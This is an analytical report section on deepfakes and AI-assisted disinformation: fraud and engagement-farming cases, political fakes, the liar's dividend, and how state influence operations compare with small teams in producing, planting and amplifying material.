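Other fraudsters leave most of the original recording alone. Ahmed describes a scam that used genuine footage of Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, and replaced only the sound, using a cloned voice that promised returns of $40,000 a month. Viewers who had learned to look for signs of a faked face would have found none, because the face was real.

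Resemble AI's 2025 count includes 289 incidents of consumer fraud and 41 of corporate fraud, together about a fifth of its total. Its loss figures are much less reliable. The company puts documented losses at $1.28 billion, but its subtotals of $1.34 billion for consumers and $74.9 million for companies add up to more than that. A single $700 million incident makes up over half of the consumer losses. Because 83% of the consumer incidents have no stated loss, the consumer subtotal comes from only about 50 cases.

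Official figures don't depend on press coverage, but they often cover more than deepfakes. Ahmed cites an FBI figure of nearly $893 million for losses to AI-enabled scams in 2025. A scam can use AI without faking a face or voice, for instance to write messages, and some victims never learn whether AI was involved. Australia's corporate regulator counted A$7.4 million in losses from investment scams that impersonated the country's ten most recognisable public figures. Some of those scams may have used ordinary photographs.

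Criminal organisations too large to count as small teams also commit many frauds. Victims rarely know who defrauded them, so these totals cannot show how much of the money went to individuals.

### Engagement farming

Engagement farmers earn money from views, and they earn the same amount whether viewers are fooled, amused or angry. *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (Dupré, 2026) describes a group of X accounts that altered photographs of celebrities and attached invented stories. On 2 November 2026, one account posted pictures in which the singer Miley Cyrus looked dangerously thin, and blamed a divorce. A week later, the same account showed her several sizes larger and asked how her body had changed so quickly. The later image was a photograph of the actress Lena Dunham with Cyrus's face on it.

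Other posts falsely showed celebrities pregnant, with bottles of alcohol or with new lovers. One account replaced Cyrus's fiancé with a "mystery woman" but did not change the clothes. Another post showed the 14-year-old daughter of Beyoncé and Jay-Z smoking a cigarette that was not in the original photograph.

Dupré reasonably infers the motive from the accounts' verified status, which lets them collect payments from X when posts spread, although none of the account holders answered her questions. Many of the accounts were in Africa, most often Nigeria, according to X's account information, and some claimed to be in the United States. They regularly commented on one another's pictures, probably to help them spread, which can partly make up for having few followers.

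Convincing images are cheap enough to make that a maker can profit even when most of them earn nothing. At the earlier estimate of 80 cents each, 100 images cost $80, so the batch is profitable if a single image brings in more than that.

Some celebrity fakes spread without an obvious scandal. In October 2026, Fear used a fake picture of the actress Mia Goth, in *A fake Mia Goth selfie fooled the internet*, to ask whether social media had become a breeding ground for "parasocial" drama, which grows out of fans' one-sided attachment to celebrities. The following month, Dupré found a different fake that showed Goth barefoot, with a caption saying she was homeless. She was wearing shoes in the original photographs. The selfie's success doesn't show that its maker wanted money, since a fan or a prankster could have made the same picture.

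Nobody seems to have a separate count of fakes made for engagement. The nearest category in Resemble AI's database is "brand and reputation", the largest, with 773 of about 2,400 incidents. It also includes fake endorsements, impersonation and defamation, so it is a poor guide to how many makers wanted views. Dupré reports that the altered photographs were gaining traction but gives no view counts or payments, so it is hard to tell whether the people running the accounts make a living from them or get little in return.

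The effect on the celebrity is partly like that of a sexual fake. A degrading picture of someone's body can hurt them even if every reader knows it is fake, whereas a false story about a miscarriage does more damage if people believe it.

### Political fakes

Candidates, campaign staff, paid consultants, supporters and people who just want to make a joke all create political fakes. Some use them to attack an opponent, but many use them to praise someone they like. The pictures may reach an audience through a politician's own account or through supporters who share them.

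Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, analysed a sample of 70 items from the 2024 US presidential election, taken from an incident database at Purdue University. They sorted the items by whether each looked realistic and whether it showed its subject in a good light.

| Type | Realistic | Portrayal | Share | Number implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
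| Darkfake | Yes | Negative | 11.6% | 8 |
| Glowfake | Yes | Positive | 10.1% | 7 |
| Foefake | No | Negative | 34.8% | 24 |
| Fanfake | No | Positive | 43.5% | 30 |

The percentages fit 69 items rather than 70, so the researchers probably could not classify one. The sample was also small, and it was not random, since an item could enter the database only after somebody had noticed it. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share of darkfakes could be anywhere between about 6% and 21%.

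Wack and colleagues use "deepfake" more broadly than this report, whose definition requires media to look realistic and so excludes, for example, a candidate dressed as a superhero. Only 15 of their items were realistic, and 8 of those were negative. The low figure of 11.6% therefore largely reflects how many obvious fantasies were in the sample, and doesn't show that makers of realistic fakes are mostly friendly.

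The study shows that people often use these tools for politics without trying to deceive anyone. Supporters of Donald Trump shared pictures of him with P'Nut, a squirrel whose killing by animal control officers had become a political cause. A voter can enjoy such a picture, and perhaps feel warmer towards the candidate, without believing it shows a real event.

Interviews from the same year suggest something similar. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. The 35 people in Taiwan were mostly fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and officials who work against manipulation. The 37 in India also included influencers, advertisers and political consultants who make political material.

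The fact-checkers and journalists had expected a flood of deceptive deepfakes but saw relatively few. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, through labels or a cartoonish style, because they feared legal trouble and damage to their reputations. They wanted to persuade people, and could do so with flattering material that nobody mistook for a real recording. The Indian technology reporter Nilesh Christopher told the researchers that people were using deepfakes only for voter outreach and political memes.

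The interviewees in Taiwan worried more about distortion than about any single fake. Distortion here means trying to make an opinion look more common than it is. AI can reword one message many times, so that the copies seem to come from different people and are harder for software to catch. It also makes translation cheap, and neither use requires a realistic picture.

Creators who agree to speak to researchers are probably more careful than those who refuse, and someone who had secretly faked a scandal would have had good reason to refuse. The interviews are therefore better evidence about professional creators, who have clients and a reputation to lose, than about anonymous ones, who can easily abandon an account.

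Evidence from 2026 consists mostly of individual cases. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted AI-generated videos that made his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, appear to say things she had not said. According to Ahmed, the posts carried the label "Made with Grok Imagine" but lacked the disclaimer that state law requires. In Florida, the congressional candidate Dan Bilzerian posted a two-and-a-half-minute AI-generated video that used antisemitic tropes against his opponent. Both men posted under their own names, so concern for reputation does not keep every politician from posting such videos.

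There seems to be no count of deepfakes in the 2026 US midterm elections comparable to the 2024 sample yet. Resemble AI's database held 10 political incidents worldwide for most of September 2026, and 36 of consumer fraud. Given how cases enter the database, these numbers could reflect what journalists were covering as much as what people were making. IdentifAI classed 24.6% of its 10,000 incidents from 2020 to 2026 as political, according to Biometric Update, but that figure covers all countries and does not separate election campaigns from other politics.

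### Does cheaper production mean more deception?

Lyu argues in Fortune that the problem is growing because almost anyone can now make a convincing video, and the quality and number of fakes are rising together. Sceptics reply that false material was never scarce, and that deception is limited by how many people want a false story and how many see it.

A rough formula helps to separate the two claims:

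people deceived = number of fakes × average number of viewers × share of viewers who believe

Cheap tools increase the number of fakes, but not necessarily the number of people deceived. Suppose 100 fakes reach 10,000 people each and 5% of viewers believe them. If no one sees more than one fake, 50,000 people are deceived. If the number of fakes rises to 1,000 and each still reaches 10,000 people, the total rises to 500,000. But if the fakes compete for the same limited attention and reach only 1,000 people each, the total stays at 50,000.

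*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports two experiments with 5,750 Americans. In the first, participants scrolled through an imitation news feed that contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. Some saw it as a deepfake video, while others heard it as audio or read it as text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed the scandal had happened, but the audio and text were about as convincing.

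That is worrying evidence of how easily people believe false stories, but it gives little support to the idea that realistic video is especially persuasive, because a written headline worked about as well. The story and the viewer's politics seem to matter more than the format. The videos were made with older methods, so a better fake might be more effective today, but the success of plain text suggests that poor image quality was not the main obstacle.

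A fake can also change how people feel about a politician. Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2021), in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, showed some of their 278 Dutch participants a deepfake in which a Christian Democratic politician appeared to joke about the crucifixion. Those viewers thought less of him than a control group did, but their opinion of his party did not change overall. It fell only in a small group of religious voters whom the researchers had expected the joke to offend most. The researchers measured attitudes straight after one viewing, so they could not tell how long the effect lasted or whether anyone would have voted differently.

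More recent work has not overturned these findings. AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026), an essay on the research, concludes that deepfakes can mislead people, but not necessarily more effectively than written falsehoods or real pictures taken out of context.

Such experiments cannot measure reach, because the researcher shows the fake to every participant. Observational studies are more useful for that. Livernoche and colleagues found that harmful deepfakes received a tiny share of views in the Canadian election, which supports the sceptics, at least for elections that the press and rival campaigns watch closely.

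After Taiwan required social media companies to verify the identity of financial advertisers, investment scam advertisements fell by 96%, according to Ahmed. The tools for generating them were as cheap as before. Other things may also have changed, and some fraudsters may have moved to private messages, but such a large fall suggests that access to an audience was a serious constraint.

Whether cheaper and easier production increases harm therefore depends on the use. The need for distribution limits political fakes quite strongly, since a fake that few voters see can hardly change an election. It limits engagement farmers too, but they can tolerate a very high failure rate, so lower costs help them more. A fraudster with a cloned voice and a telephone number doesn't need a public audience, nor does a student with a nudify app, so cheaper and easier production probably increases the harm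 from those two uses directly.

### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also help people who never make one, by making it easier to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. A politician caught on a recording can claim that it is a deepfake, and the claim becomes more plausible as more people learn what the tools can do.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about politicians' real scandals from text or video. Some then read a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, while others read an apology or received no response.

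The false claim raised support for the politician when participants had only read about the scandal, and it worked better than apologising or staying silent. It was largely ineffective when they had seen a video. It did not lower their general trust in the media. These experiments therefore found a real liar's dividend, but it was strongest for written reports, which have less to do with deepfakes than video does.

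Other research has found a wider effect on trust. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Only about one in six believed the insult was real, but about a third were unsure. People who saw short clips were more often unsure than those who saw the full video, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals the trick. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. The researchers did not assign people to feel unsure, so this link is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the difference between the clips.

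AlgoSoc treats this loss of trust as a greater danger than deception. An unnamed security expert who works with political campaigns made a similar point to CBS News in *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*: "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything." Some extra doubt is reasonable when convincing fakes are common, but it becomes harmful when people doubt real and fake material equally, or doubt only what they dislike. Barari and colleagues found signs of this selective doubt in their second experiment, which asked people to tell real political videos from deepfakes. Partisanship made a large difference to how well people judged the real videos but not the fake ones.

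Genuine evidence can lose credibility even when nobody shown in it has denied that it is real. Ahmed recounts that in July 2026 a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell in hospital spread online, and that after it was exposed, people wrongly called a real photograph of him fake.

The finding that false denials do little to discredit video may not last. Schiff and colleagues published their experiments before consumer tools could generate video with matching speech from a text prompt. People who have since made such clips on their phones may more readily believe that a genuine recording of a politician is fake.

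## How small teams differ from state disinformation campaigns

State campaigns and small teams often use the same image tools. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that Microsoft and others consider aligned with the Russian government, has impersonated news outlets since 2023. In 2025 the London nonprofit Reset Tech and the Finnish software company CheckFirst examined its fake pictures, some of which supposedly showed Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris. SightEngine, an image-analysis tool, rated several of them 99% likely to have come from an image generator called Flux, according to Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*.

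Hobbyists also use Flux, which is made by the German company Black Forest Labs. It is one of the two model families whose adapters Hawkins and colleagues searched for deepfakes of real people. The company releases open-weight models and also runs hosted services (Black Forest Labs, 2026), so the finding doesn't show whether the operators downloaded a model or used a hosted service.

SightEngine's score is an estimate, and the pictures carried no metadata that could confirm it. The researchers also gave Flux prompts such as "angry Muslim men" and got pictures in a very similar style, which adds a little support, though another generator might have produced much the same. The conclusion that the campaign used consumer tools doesn't depend on identifying Flux, because Aleksandra Atanasova of Reset Tech saw no sign of custom AI tools, only image and voice generators that anyone can use.

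Other campaigns have also used commercial tools. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the network-analysis company Graphika, describes a pro-China operation called Spamouflage whose fake news presenters almost certainly came from Synthesia, a commercial British video service. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that accounts likely based in China had used ChatGPT to make images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), from Hybrid CoE, a European centre that studies covert threats, concludes that Russian influence networks rely on tools from the open market because the country's AI ambitions exceed its abilities.

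### A framework for comparing them

Investigators often describe influence operations with the ABC framework, which Camille François proposed in 2019. It separates the actor (who is behind the material), the behaviour (what they do to produce and promote it, such as running fake accounts) and the content (what the material says or shows). Other researchers have suggested adding distribution (the networks that carry the material to an audience) and effect (what the material changes).

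A picture directly shows only its content, and investigators must infer everything else from it. An investigator who has identified the image tool may therefore still know very little about who used it.

| Point of comparison | Small teams, typically | State campaigns, typically |
|---|---|---|
| Aim (actor) | Money, sexual images, humiliation, a joke or support for a cause | A government's interests, often pursued by dividing or distracting an audience |
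| Money (actor) | The maker's own, and often very little | Staff, contractors and paid promotion |
| Answerability to law (actor) | High for makers who are identifiable and live where the harm occurs | Low, because operators usually work from abroad |
| Persistence (behaviour) | From one picture to a run of posts | Years, with new accounts and websites after exposure |
| Concealment (behaviour) | The maker's own name, if anything | The sponsor as well, behind invented people and organisations |
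| Targets (content) | A classmate, a relative, a celebrity or a candidate | Electorates, foreign governments and public institutions |
| Distribution | Private messages, the maker's own followers, advertisements | Fake outlets, networks of fake accounts, real newsrooms |
| Effect | Can be severe with a tiny audience | Usually depends on reaching many people |

Aim is perhaps the hardest of these differences to judge from outside. An engagement farmer may flood a platform with sensational pictures to earn money from views, while a state operator may do the same to draw attention away from something else. In Taiwan, a mistranslated government alert described a satellite passing overhead as a missile launch. According to Daepp and colleagues, a burst of AI-reworded posts followed. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared such bursts to an attack that overloads a website with requests.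 Such a campaign can work even if few people believe any particular post.

The row on law also has important exceptions, because legal deterrence depends more on whether the authorities can find and reach a maker than on whether a government is paying. An Indian influencer told Daepp and colleagues that an arrest had made him more careful about the accuracy of his posts, and in Taiwan, sharing a deepfake of a candidate can lead to prison. These risks deter people who live in the country and post under a consistent identity, but they do much less to deter people who are abroad or can abandon an account, as many individual makers are or can.

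### How a state campaign works

A campaign usually begins with an existing dispute. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) described two covert operations whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The first, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", originated in Russia and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The second, "Bogus Bylines", originated in Iran and published articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States.

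In May 2026, the Russian operators claimed to have written to schools in Lima from a fake email address that appeared to belong to Peruvian education officials. The message told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory is especially divisive in Poland. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators needed to know that a Peruvian school event could cause a quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians, but they didn't need a realistic image.

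#### Producing the material

AI tools let operators tell the same story in many forms. Reset Tech and CheckFirst found 230 distinct items from Operation Overload between July 2023 and June 2024 (about 19 a month), and 587 in the eight months to May 2025 (about 73 a month). The items included pictures, videos, QR codes and fake websites, and several often pushed the same story. Some of the rise may be due to the researchers getting better at finding the campaign's work, but most of the newer items involved AI.

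One video used real footage of Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, talking about a prize she had won. The operators replaced her voice with a clone that urged Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right party AfD. The method is the same as in the investment scam that used Anthony Albanese's face, and a single person could have made the video.

State-backed material is often lower in quality than what a careful hobbyist makes. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and garbled lettering across the operations they reviewed. CopyCop, a Russia-linked network, published articles that still contained instructions to the language model. Falsos Amigos, a network that very likely operated from China, disguised articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN as independent news but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures.

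Job incentives may explain some of this carelessness. Breaking Defense (2024) describes rank-and-file Russian propagandists whose managers count their comments and posts, which gives them little reason to be creative. Someone trying to defraud a particular family, by contrast, earns nothing from a bad fake. Poor quality is therefore weak evidence that an amateur made a picture.

#### Planting it

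A story looks more credible when it appears to come from an independent outlet, so state operators imitate real outlets or create new ones. Doppelgänger, an operation that Meta and the US Treasury have linked to the Russian government, copied the websites of The Washington Post and Fox News at slightly different addresses. CopyCop mostly invents local news sites. It set up more than 200 websites in 2025, including some that posed as fact-checkers in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

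Dark Clark went further and created an organisation with real employees, the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform about the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators appeared to control the centre through an invented person and recruited local people to do research. The recruits apparently didn't know about the Russian connection, and much of what the centre published was their own work rather than AI output. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. They mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior.

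The Iranian operators relied on the credibility of real publications. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve long articles and draft messages to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those journalists' names at about a dozen outlets, from July 2025 to October 2026.

Operators must work to conceal themselves at this stage because a front has to look local. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. *OpenAI blocked ChatGPT accounts linked to Russia for covert influence campaign* recounts that the operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked for English, and told the model to remove signs that a Russian speaker had written the text. In Taiwan, foreign operators had long given themselves away by making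 mistakes when they converted mainland China's simplified characters to the traditional ones used on the island. Daepp and colleagues found that AI helps them avoid those mistakes.

#### Amplifying it

Operation Overload shares its material on more than 600 Telegram channels and through automated accounts on X and Bluesky. According to CheckFirst's summary, *Operation Overload*, the operators also hire amplification networks on X. The Telegram figure makes the campaign's foreign reach look larger than it is. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* left Telegram out because the posts there often seem to be meant for Russian speakers.

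The operators also email their fakes to journalists and fact-checkers and ask them to investigate. Coverage spreads the story even if the outlet stamps "FAKE" across the picture, and checking it takes up the newsroom's time. Gilbert reports up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients since September 2024, while CheckFirst recorded more than 700 emails, according to its summary. Both figures could be right, since sending 700 emails to each of 240 recipients would make 168,000. The larger number is probably an upper limit that assumes every email went to everyone.

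This tactic requires an organised mailing list and months of repetition. The security company Recorded Future (2024) cites a count of more than 800 research and media organisations that the campaign had targeted by June 2024, and sees evidence that it took extensive time and resources. The campaign's budget is not public, so the cost is hard to estimate.

#### Adapting after exposure

An individual who loses an account may give up or start again, depending on whether the work still pays. State-backed operators usually start again. Researchers have tracked one state-backed campaign, Spamouflage, since 2019. Another, Operation Overload, first appeared on TikTok in May 2025, when Bluesky had already suspended 65% of the operation's fake accounts on its own platform.

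Operators can also change tools when a company bans them, so a ban makes their work less convenient but doesn't necessarily stop it. OpenAI exposed a Russia-origin operation called "Stop News" in October 2024 and found it active again a year later. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the operators were using ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other companies' models.

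### What AI changed at one state-backed site

The most direct measurement of what AI adds to a state-backed operation concerns text rather than images. In another paper titled *Generative Propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and Clemson University had traced it to a Russian influence operation. The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, or about 94 a day.

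Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles from partisan outlets and replaced the outlets' names with its own. After that date it reworded the articles, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere on the same day. One article from the first day of the change included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Because the switch was sudden, the researchers could compare the same operation with and without AI.

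After the switch, the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had slowed in the two months before, so the researchers used the busier period before that slowdown as their baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious. They can't rule out that the operators also hired people or changed something else in September.

The site also drew on a wider range of sources. An AI can translate a Russian article or give a neutral one a hostile slant, so the operators no longer depended on outlets that already shared their tone. To measure the range of topics, the researchers used entropy:

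H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an article that belongs to topic i. H is zero if the whole article is about one topic, and rises as the article divides more evenly among several. The average H rose about 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45. A typical article therefore mixed more topics, though the site as a whole did not necessarily cover more. Articles about guns and crime also became more common, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

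To test persuasion, researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the invasion of Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it, and asked how far each person agreed with the article's main point. Both sets raised agreement well above the level among people who had not read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the website about equally credible in both periods.

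AI therefore let these operators produce more material without an obvious loss of quality, but it did not make the material more convincing. The older articles are a fairly demanding comparison because professional partisan writers wrote most of them. Still, 20 articles on one subject can't show that quality held up everywhere.

The 2.4-fold rise in articles also does not show that influence rose 2.4-fold. Most of DC Weekly's articles seem to have served to make the site look like a working newspaper. The operators used the site to introduce more than a dozen invented stories, including one that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including some members of the US Congress, repeated the yacht story. The study measured how AI changed the articles that filled out the site, but it provides little evidence about whether AI improved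 the invented stories or how many people saw them.

Its results also do not apply to pictures, because a badly generated photograph can make a whole website look suspicious, while a reader may not notice that a language model has rewritten an article.

### Measuring how far a campaign spreads

Investigator Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale in 2020 to compare influence operations whose effect on opinion nobody can measure directly. It ranks them by how far their material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

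| Category | How far the material spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond the first community on each |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social networks |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

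OpenAI placed Dark Clark in category 5, the first operation it has disrupted at that level. The Polish politician's reaction may be part of the reason. OpenAI put the Iranian articles in category 4 because real outlets published them. It put the same operators' social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies, in category 2.

OpenAI says it has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and that operations tend to spread further when they get material into real media than when they rely on fake accounts. The Iranian operation fits this pattern well. It placed only about six articles a month, but one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. It is unknown how many of them opened any of the articles.

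Most of the operations in *Cheap Tricks* stayed near the bottom of the scale. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that AI-assisted operations still reach few genuine users, based on public counts of likes, comments and shares. Operation Undercut, which is aligned with Russia, spreads anti-Ukraine material in European countries. During Moldova's September 2025 election, for example, Graphika saw posts from the operation that accused the country's president of corruption. These seemed to circulate mainly among the operation's own accounts and others that amplify it.

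View counts may overstate how many people these campaigns reach. Shadow Play, a group of pro-China YouTube channels, collected 120 million views for more than 4,500 videos, or about 27,000 each. But some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake, so Graphika doubts that the audience was as large as it looked. Operation Overload's 13 TikTok accounts drew 3 million views before the platform intervened, but it is also unclear how many of those views came from people who paid attention.

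These campaigns may still matter. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, judged that CopyCop had become highly visible, even though its own posts got little engagement. A false story can start on a website with almost no readers and become widely known once somebody else repeats it, as the yacht story did. Researchers can also study only the operations they have caught, which may be the clumsiest ones.

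Operators are unreliable judges of their own success. The Russians behind Dark Clark took credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) describes these reports as updates for their bosses, so the writers had a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI warned against taking the claims at face value. The press stories that OpenAI could match to the fakes are better evidence.

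The scale measures spread rather than resources or harm, so a single picture can score highly. The fake photograph of the damaged bridge in Lancaster led Network Rail to stop trains and carry out inspections, which arguably puts that one post in category 6, above either of the operations OpenAI exposed in October. A sexual image that five students pass around would stay in category 1, however badly it hurt the girl in it. The scale works for campaigns that need an audience, but it should not be used to rank harms that don't depend on reaching one.

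### Cases between the categories

#### Contractors

Governments often pay companies to run campaigns for them. In early 2024, researchers found a network of fake accounts on X aimed at politicians and ordinary users in the United States and Canada. Meta and OpenAI traced it to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm, and journalists then reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had funded the work. *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, DFRLab, found more than 100 accounts with lifelike AI-generated portraits. Several accounts sometimes used slightly different pictures of the same invented man, so the researchers suspected the portraits came from Midjourney, a consumer image service that returns four pictures at a time.

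This was a state campaign because the government paid for it, even though a private firm did the work. DFRLab also found a separate pro-Israel network with no known link to STOIC. Its portraits looked much the same, with studio lighting and smooth skin, and they don't show whether a government, a company or a few enthusiasts ran the network.

Some contractors have many clients. After OpenAI exposed Sneer Review, an operation that probably originated in China, Graphika saw accounts using the same methods to post both for and against China, and in support of Russia, the Iranian opposition and India's governing party. A government with a consistent policy would be unlikely to pay for all these posts, so Graphika thinks a commercial operator was serving several customers. An Indian client told Daepp and colleagues that she hired people to post comments supporting her, then found that the same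 accounts had previously posted for the party she opposed.

The Iranian operation in OpenAI's October report also looked like the work of a company for hire, but OpenAI could not identify the company or its client. OpenAI also did not name who was behind Dark Clark, although the evidence pointed towards a Russian organisation that reportedly succeeded the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin. An operator's country does not prove that its government is the sponsor. Proof requires further evidence, such as payments or internal documents.

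In *Putin's trolls return with AI-powered media fakes*, Euromaidan Press relays a report that ties the CopyCop network to a former sheriff's deputy from Florida, and says Russia's military intelligence agency backs the network. Someone who met only the former deputy might reasonably take the operation for a small team.

#### Volunteers and unwitting helpers

Many people help a state campaign without being paid by it. The members of Congress who repeated the yacht story didn't need to know where it came from, and repeating it didn't make them part of the campaign. Someone who likes the story enough to generate a picture of Zelenskyy on a yacht may help the Russian government as much as its own staff do.

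The researchers at Dark Clark's front organisation, by contrast, worked for the campaign, apparently in good faith and without knowing its purpose. An employee's honest denial therefore does not settle who controls a suspicious organisation.

Media networks with a public identity are harder to classify as small teams or state campaigns. In February 2026, OpenAI banned accounts connected to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, and called the activity "Fish Food". Glavnoe.in.ua's *OpenAI banned a set of accounts that generated Russian propaganda content* says at least some of the accounts were probably in Russia. A well-known network can openly support a government while hiding some of the accounts that post its material, but neither the support nor the hidden accounts establish who funds it.

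#### Commercial networks

A network of accounts can look like foreign interference but have no political purpose. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes about 45,000 accounts on X, very likely automated or otherwise fake, that had promoted a single nudifier service since April 2025 with slight variations on the same text. An investigator who considered only the number of accounts and their repetitive posts might have suspected a state campaign, but the aim was to sell sexual images.

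Political content can also have a commercial motive. Graphika found YouTube channels that used cloned voices of Oprah Winfrey, Arnold Schwarzenegger and other celebrities to praise India's rise as a world power. Views increased, but the videos attracted few likes or comments. The channels may have belonged to a political operator, to someone earning money from patriotic viewers, or to one and then the other. According to Daepp and colleagues, content farms (businesses that build audiences on many accounts) can later sell those accounts to a political buyer, often after deleting the old posts.

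#### Governments that post openly

Some governments post AI images under their own names. These posts fall outside the definition of a state disinformation campaign because nobody conceals who is posting. In May 2025 the White House's official X account shared an AI-generated picture of President Trump dressed as pope. DFRLab recounts that in 2023 RT, a Russian state outlet, shared the fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon from its verified account.

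When a government posts under its own name, readers can consider its motives and hold it responsible, but a realistic fake can still do harm. People who trust an official account may believe a picture there more readily than the same picture from a stranger. An official account can also spread a fake that somebody else made, so knowing who posted a picture doesn't establish who made it. RT posted the explosion picture, but that isn't evidence that RT created it.

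### Does AI give small teams the power of a state?

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that AI makes strong propaganda capabilities available to small organisations "and even individuals using commodity hardware and software". The paper deals with small language models that run on a person's own computer, where no company can see the requests. Whether the claim is right depends on which of a state's capabilities are meant.

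AI has greatly reduced the cost of producing material. During the 2016 US election, about 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak, or about 2.5 per person, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. This doesn't show how fast they could write, because the items included memes, blogs and invented personas, and the staff had other work. At 4 cents an image, one person could now generate 1,000 pictures for $40, or 1,000 convincing ones for about $800 at the success rate assumed earlier.

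AI tools also make it easier to work across languages. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian political consultant, told Daepp and colleagues that ChatGPT let him understand staff who wrote in languages he didn't speak, so he could work anywhere in the country. Tasks that once needed a designer or a photographer, such as making logos for a fake news site or portraits for fake accounts, now take minutes. A competent individual can match a state campaign at all of these tasks and may well beat it in image quality.

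An image generator does not give a small team a distribution network. The Internet Research Agency used 470 pages, groups and accounts to reach an estimated 126 million Facebook users. According to LAist, Nimmo said that AI gave the operations OpenAI disrupted in early 2024 more material and better translations, but did not solve their main problem, which was reaching people in a credible way. Most of the campaigns that Graphika examined a year later still had that problem, even though they had far more money than a typical small team.

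AI also doesn't supply real people. Dark Clark's recruits in Latin America did original research that gave their centre a real body of work. One person can generate a website with 20 invented researchers in an afternoon, but a journalist won't be able to meet any of them. A state can also protect its operators from foreign courts, but software can't give that protection to a teenager who lives in the same town as the victim.

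AI tools partly close the gap in persistence between small teams and state campaigns. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* found that AI personas kept a very consistent style of expression, which would let one person maintain many of them for a long time but might also make them easier to detect. Software can keep posting unattended, but someone has to replace banned accounts, pay for services and decide what to say when events change. A salaried team will usually keep doing this work for longer than a volunteer.

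The argument that small teams can have state-like power is stronger on platforms that recommend posts from accounts people don't follow. Operation Overload got 3 million views on TikTok with only 13 accounts, which one person could run. This is a single, favourable example, and TikTok soon demoted the accounts and later removed them. But it shows that getting a brief burst of attention does not always require a large network.

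Small teams can also buy distribution from the market that sells amplification to state campaigns. Operation Overload hired networks on X, and whoever promoted the nudifier had access to 45,000 accounts. For a small team with money, fake followers and paid promotion may now cost more than the pictures. Fake followers don't necessarily bring real viewers, though. Some state campaigns have had thousands of accounts and hardly any genuine comments.

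## How images are marked with their origin

Some companies mark the pictures their image tools produce so that people can check a picture's origin. The two methods they use are Content Credentials, which are signed records attached to the file, and invisible watermarks, which are signals hidden in the pixels that a matching detector can read.

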